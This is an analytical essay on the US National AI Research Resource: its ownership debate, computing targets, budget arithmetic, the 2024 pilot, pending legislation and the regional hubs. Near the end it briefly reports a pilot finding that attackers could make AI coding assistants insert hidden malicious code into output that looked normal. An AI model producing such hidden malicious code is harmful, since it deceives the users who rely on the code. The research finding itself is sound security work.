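More than a year before the final plan, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society objected mainly to who would own the NAIRR's computers. They argued that the government would have to license the infrastructure from the same large companies whose dominance the NAIRR was supposed to offset, and that public money would then make those companies stronger and harder to regulate. They also argued that cloud companies' influence goes beyond selling computing time, because they provide the tools and working environments that shape how people do AI research. They suggested spending the money on scholarships for underrepresented students, research into AI's social effects, and ways for the people most harmed by AI to influence its use.

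Researchers connected with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had led the campaign for the NAIRR, replied in The Hill that AI research power was already concentrated in private companies and that failing to build the resource would concentrate it further. This is a fair argument against doing nothing, but it does not show that buying cloud services is better than building public machines or adopting the institutes' other proposals.

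In their blueprint, *Building a National AI Research Resource*, Ho, King and colleagues (2021) at Stanford dealt with the first of those choices more carefully and found that owning computers is cheaper when demand is close to continuous. Suppose an owned machine costs $240 a day whether or not anyone uses it, and a similar one rents for $20 an hour. Renting is cheaper for anyone who needs fewer than 12 hours a day, but at 24 hours the rental bill is $480, twice the cost of owning. Commercial clouds, however, can expand quickly and have software that many AI researchers already know. Ho and colleagues recommended starting with subsidised cloud services while testing publicly owned machines in a pilot. They disclosed that HAI receives money and cloud computing from donors including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and that Stanford had lobbied for the law that created the Task Force, but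 said that no donor had any part in the work.

The NAIRR Task Force gave public machines a bigger role. It wanted to begin with existing resources, pay for more AI computing at established research sites, and negotiate discounted cloud contracts. Demand for public research computers already exceeded supply, so on cost grounds it makes sense to own machines for the steady part of the work and rent more for peaks. A mixture also suits some sellers. FedScoop reported that IBM, which has a smaller cloud business than Amazon or Microsoft, had recommended a "federated, hybrid cloud approach".

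The resource would draw on a mix of suppliers, including the large supercomputers that universities and national laboratories were already running. This disproves the strongest version of the objection about dependence on industry, in which the AI Now Institute and Data & Society saw "no plausible path forward" without relying on the industry's platforms.

The resource could still depend heavily on a few large technology companies. The NAIRR Task Force set no limit on the share of computing that could come from commercial clouds. It capped each provider's award at $200 million, about a quarter of a $750 million funding round, but did not cap what one company could earn from several awards and contracts. For the first cloud services, it pointed to two existing federal programmes that buy from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, one of which also buys from IBM. Federal agencies that keep their data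 on a commercial cloud could add to this dependence, because that company's computers are usually the fastest place to analyse the data. Even a university that buys its own supercomputer will probably fill it with Nvidia's GPUs.

The resource would therefore have to rely on large companies to some extent, which would depend on purchasing decisions that the Task Force left to others. The Task Force asked for public annual reports on what each provider contributes. If those reports also listed what each company is paid, outsiders could see whether the public share of the resource was growing or shrinking.

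## How much computing it would supply, what it would cost and what has been built

### The computing targets

The NAIRR Task Force measured computing in node-hours. A node is a computer with four GPUs, so one node-hour equals four GPU-hours. The NAIRR would start with 48 to 60 million node-hours a year, enough to give 50,000 researchers and students about 1,000 node-hours each. It would later supply 140 to 180 million a year, enough to give 150,000 people the same amount.

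The Task Force did not convert these targets into numbers of GPUs. If every GPU ran for all 8,760 hours of the year, the first target would require about 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs and the later one about 64,000 to 82,000. But GPUs stop for repairs and sit idle between jobs. At 80 percent use, the later target would require roughly 80,000 to 103,000.

An analysis for the NAIRR Task Force found 404,858 researchers at US institutions who had published at least one AI-related paper between 2016 and 2021, but only 14,619 who had published five or more. If the resource reached 150,000 users, most would therefore be students or occasional AI researchers, which would affect how much computing they need.

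The Task Force said the initial capacity could instead serve 25,000 people at 1,000 hours each, plus up to 40 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3. This split implies 625,000 node-hours, or 2.5 million GPU-hours, per team.

That looks generous for a single training run. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which requires roughly 3.15 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's A100, the usual data-centre GPU while the Task Force was working, might sustain 125 trillion operations a second, or 40 percent of its advertised peak. At that speed one run takes 700,000 GPU-hours, so each team could do three or four. Perhaps the Task Force had older GPUs in mind, or it allowed for the failed runs and experiments that are part of any real project.

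### Training a trillion-parameter model

The NAIRR Task Force wanted at least one supercomputer capable of training models with 1 trillion parameters, preferably from the start. This specification is loose because the parameter count mostly determines how much memory training needs. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes in all, which 200 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each could hold. The time and cost of training also depend on how much text the model is trained on and how many of its parameters it uses at once.

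For a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, the standard estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 used, would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Training it on 20 trillion tokens, which is closer to recent practice, would take 1.2 × 10^26, or 67 times as many. A mixture-of-experts model needs less computing because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it used 30 billion out of a trillion, training would take about 3 percent as much computing as for a model that used all of them. The two models above a trillion parameters that the Task Force mentioned, from Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, were both mixture-of-experts models.

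The table shows how much of a full year of the NAIRR's computing the dense run on 20 trillion tokens would use. The calculation uses assumed speeds of 125 trillion operations a second for an A100 and 400 trillion for its successor, the H100.

| GPU | Share of a year at the first target | Share of a year at the later target |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 111–139% | 37–48% |
| H100 | 35–43% | 12–15% |

So the later NAIRR would have enough computing in total, if other users accepted the loss. But its GPUs would be spread across many sites, and a run like this needs thousands of them in one place with very fast connections. Under the NAIRR Task Force's $200 million cap on awards, a provider would have about $90 million for equipment. At an assumed $30,000 per H100, including its share of the server and network, that would buy 3,000 GPUs. They would take a little over three years to complete the dense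 run on 20 trillion tokens but only 17 days for the one on 300 billion, and either run would satisfy the specification. The Task Force also allowed the NAIRR to use an existing supercomputer, which would avoid the cap, but its other users would be very unlikely to go without it for months.

Company clusters have since become far larger. xAI's Colossus in Memphis had about 200,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2025. In October of that year, Amazon announced that Project Rainier, the cluster it built for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own chips. Companies kept building in 2026. Even at full size, the NAIRR would have fewer than half as many GPUs as Colossus had in 2025, spread across at least 18 providers and shared by up to 150,000 users. The Task Force defined capability as the ability to train "the most resource-intensive AI models", and its targets are now far too low for that. The NAIRR would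 still support a great deal of research on smaller models and on existing large ones.

### The $2.6 billion budget

The NAIRR Task Force budgeted $2.25 billion over six years for resource providers, $370 million for the Operating Entity and $30 million for outside evaluation. The Operating Entity's share includes an extra $10 million for start-up costs. The three amounts add up to $2.65 billion, which the report gives as about $2.6 billion.

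Providers would receive a new round of awards, worth $750 million, every two years. Each award would last up to six years, so three generations of equipment would eventually run at the same time, with the oldest due for replacement every two years. About 45 percent of an award would buy equipment. The rest would cover staff, power and maintenance, at no more than 20 percent of the equipment's purchase price each year.

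Three rounds include about $1 billion for equipment, or $12,000 to $16,000 for each of the 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs, including the server, network and storage. That would have been a tight budget for A100s, even with nothing spent on datasets, testbeds or training materials. Node-hours are also a poor unit for a target that has to last six years, because newer GPUs do more computation per hour. With H100s at $30,000, the same money would buy about 34,000 GPUs, which would supply roughly half the promised node-hours but about one and a half times the computation, because H100s are so much faster.

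The NAIRR Task Force estimated the cost per user from one unnamed agency's spending on advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. After adjusting for oversubscription, it concluded that the agency should have spent just over $1 billion. The agency had about 19,000 users, which gives $53 million per 1,000 users over six years, or roughly $8,800 per person per year. The Task Force then adjusted for expected growth in AI research to arrive at its budget, but it didn't show the steps of that calculation.

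At the agency's rate, serving 150,000 users for six years would cost about $8 billion, three and a half times what the providers would get. But the NAIRR would grow gradually. With 50,000 users in the first two years, 100,000 in the next two and 150,000 in the last two, the cost would be $5.3 billion, still more than double the budget.

Falling GPU prices could close this gap if researchers' needs did not grow. The Task Force used 2022 dollars and made no allowance for such price declines. If a given amount of computation halves in price every two and a half years, it would cost about a seventh as much in the middle of a 2023–2028 programme as in the middle of the period the agency's figures cover. But more than half of each award pays for operations, where costs fall more slowly, and few AI researchers in 2026 could manage with 2018 levels of computing.

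Lighter use seems the better answer. If 120,000 of the 150,000 users took $1,000 of computing a year, the size of the plan's startup allocation, and the other 30,000 used the old average of $8,800, the yearly cost would be about $385 million, close to the $375 million in the budget. This mix is plausible because so few people publish regularly on AI. However, the Task Force had assumed that an average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of advanced computers, and the light users here would get well under 1,000 node-hours each. At costs near the agency's, the budget looks large enough for 150,000 users, but not if they use as much computing on average as the Task Force assumed.

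### Four phases and a draft bill

The NAIRR Task Force planned four phases. In the first year, Congress would authorise and fund the NAIRR, and federal officials would choose the Operating Entity. In the second phase, the Operating Entity would hire staff, write its policies, build the portal and connect the first providers. In the third, the resource would open to users within nine months of the Operating Entity's award, and no later than 21 months after the programme's launch. The last phase would be steady operation, with equipment replaced regularly.

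The Task Force said in one place that the resource would reach full capacity "near the end of year 2" and in another that it would do so in the fourth year. Its schedule for buying equipment suggests a later date than either. The first call for providers would come around month 18, and each call would supply only a third of the capacity. Calls would be two years apart, so the third would come around month 66, near the end of the six-year budget.

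To help researchers sooner, the Task Force proposed a pilot that would pay for extra use of existing machines and wind down once the full NAIRR was running.

The draft bill would have authorised $440 million for each fiscal year from 2023 to 2028. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. Only about $65 million a year was meant for the home agency, NSF, to cover operations and evaluation, so the Task Force did not expect NSF to find the full $440 million by itself.

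### The pilot since 2024

NSF began the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. The pilot was supporting over 400 research teams when NSF called for proposals to run an operations centre, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 teams and 6,000 students. According to NSF, the pilot had passed 800 projects by September 2026. Even if each project had ten members, they and the students would total about 14,000 people, compared with the 50,000 the Task Force wanted at the start.

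Thirteen other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations joined NSF. Nvidia pledged $30 million, including $24 million of cloud computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Several offers were much smaller. Anthropic promised access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change, and Amazon promised support for at least 20 projects. NSF's list of partners' commitments may differ from what users can get today. It still includes the Department of Energy's offer of time on Summit, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory retired in 2024.

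The pledges are useful but small compared with the plan. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, had offered one million H100 GPU-hours. That is 250,000 node-hours, or about half a percent of the lower initial target for one year. It would still be enough to train GPT-3 four times at the speed assumed above, because a GPU-hour now provides much more computing than it used to. If the $44 million in cloud computing from Nvidia and Microsoft bought GPU time at $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would provide 4.4 million node-hours, about 9 percent of that target, and users would have spread it over more than one year.

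Most of the rest comes from supercomputers that the government already funds, and their contribution is harder to measure. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a company blog post, puts their combined capacity at about 3.77 exaflops (3.77 × 10^18 operations a second) and attributes the figure to NSF. If this is peak speed at the precision normally used for AI training, it equals about 3,800 H100s or 12,000 A100s, and the A100 count is roughly half of what the first target required. The total probably counts whole machines, though, and many of them also serve researchers outside the NAIRR.

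Projects in the pilot show what researchers can do with far less computing than company laboratories use. A group at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code into output that looked normal. At Cornell, a team with only a startup allocation built KnotGym, a simulation in which AI systems tie and untie knots, and found that performance fell as the knots became more complex. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. NSF presumably chose these examples because they went well, so they don't show how productive a typical allocation is.

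### What Congress has done

Congress has not passed the law that the Task Force put first in its schedule. The current House bill, the CREATE AI Act, dates from March 2025. The House Science Committee approved an amended version 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to the legislative tracking service LegiScan (*CREATE AI Act of 2025*, 2025). By early September the full House had not voted on it.

Two senators from each party introduced a Senate version in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would require NSF to establish the NAIRR within a year, but it authorises no specific sum. It also drops the draft bill's requirement for at least one large machine-learning supercomputer. The programme office could charge some users fees based on cost and spend the income without further approval from Congress. Fees might help a little, but they are a poor way to pay for a resource meant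 for people who can't afford computing. Passing this bill would make the NAIRR harder to close but not much bigger.

NSF has therefore had to pay for its share out of its general budget. The office that runs the NAIRR, Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, spent $249 million on all its programmes in fiscal year 2025, according to slides by NSF (2026). That is a little over half of the $440 million a year planned for the NAIRR alone. In its budget chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, NSF requested $655 million for all its AI work in fiscal year 2026 and promised to continue the pilot, but gave no separate amount for it.

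NSF as a whole has been under much more pressure. The administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half for 2026. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, 3 percent less than the year before, according to the university association AAU. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) again proposes a deep cut, to $3.96 billion in regular funding, but keeps AI funding at $655 million. AI is clearly a priority, but a NAIRR of the planned size would have to compete with AI research grants for the same money.

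The request also includes $81 million to continue building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which the Texas Advanced Computing Center will lead. The facility could give NAIRR users access to a much larger machine, but it serves all of science, and NSF funds it from a separate construction account.

### The regional hubs and the total so far

On 4 August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. State and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will form partnerships to give researchers, teachers and students more access to computing and to train people to use it. The hubs grew out of the pilot but will be separate from the NAIRR. Earlier in the year, NSF had described them mainly as a way to expand training, with computing and data platforms attached.

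The table compares the main sums announced so far with the $2.65 billion plan.

| Commitment | Amount | Share of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Operations centre, over five years | $35 million | 1.3% |
| NSF's data awards of July 2026 | $83 million | 3.1% |
| Regional hubs | $100 million | 3.8% |
| Partners' pledges with a stated dollar value | About $57 million | 2.2% |

Together these commitments come to about a tenth of the plan. The comparison is rough, since the data awards and hubs are not strictly part of the NAIRR, and the table leaves out time on government supercomputers and NSF's spending on the pilot. Counting that time and spending would raise the share, possibly by a lot. But none of these commitments is comparable to the $750 million that the Task Force wanted to spend on providers every two years, and NSF calls the next stage a "lean, long-term operational structure".

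The hubs could grow if NSF's partners contribute generously. NSF reported that $135 million of its money for another regional programme, the Regional Innovation Engines, had attracted more than $1.5 billion in matching commitments within two years. At the same ratio, the hubs would draw about $1.1 billion, over 40 percent of the NAIRR budget. That estimate is optimistic, because the Engines develop local industries and give companies a commercial reason to invest. State governments may also want their own universities to come first, and researchers in states without a hub would then depend on the national pool.
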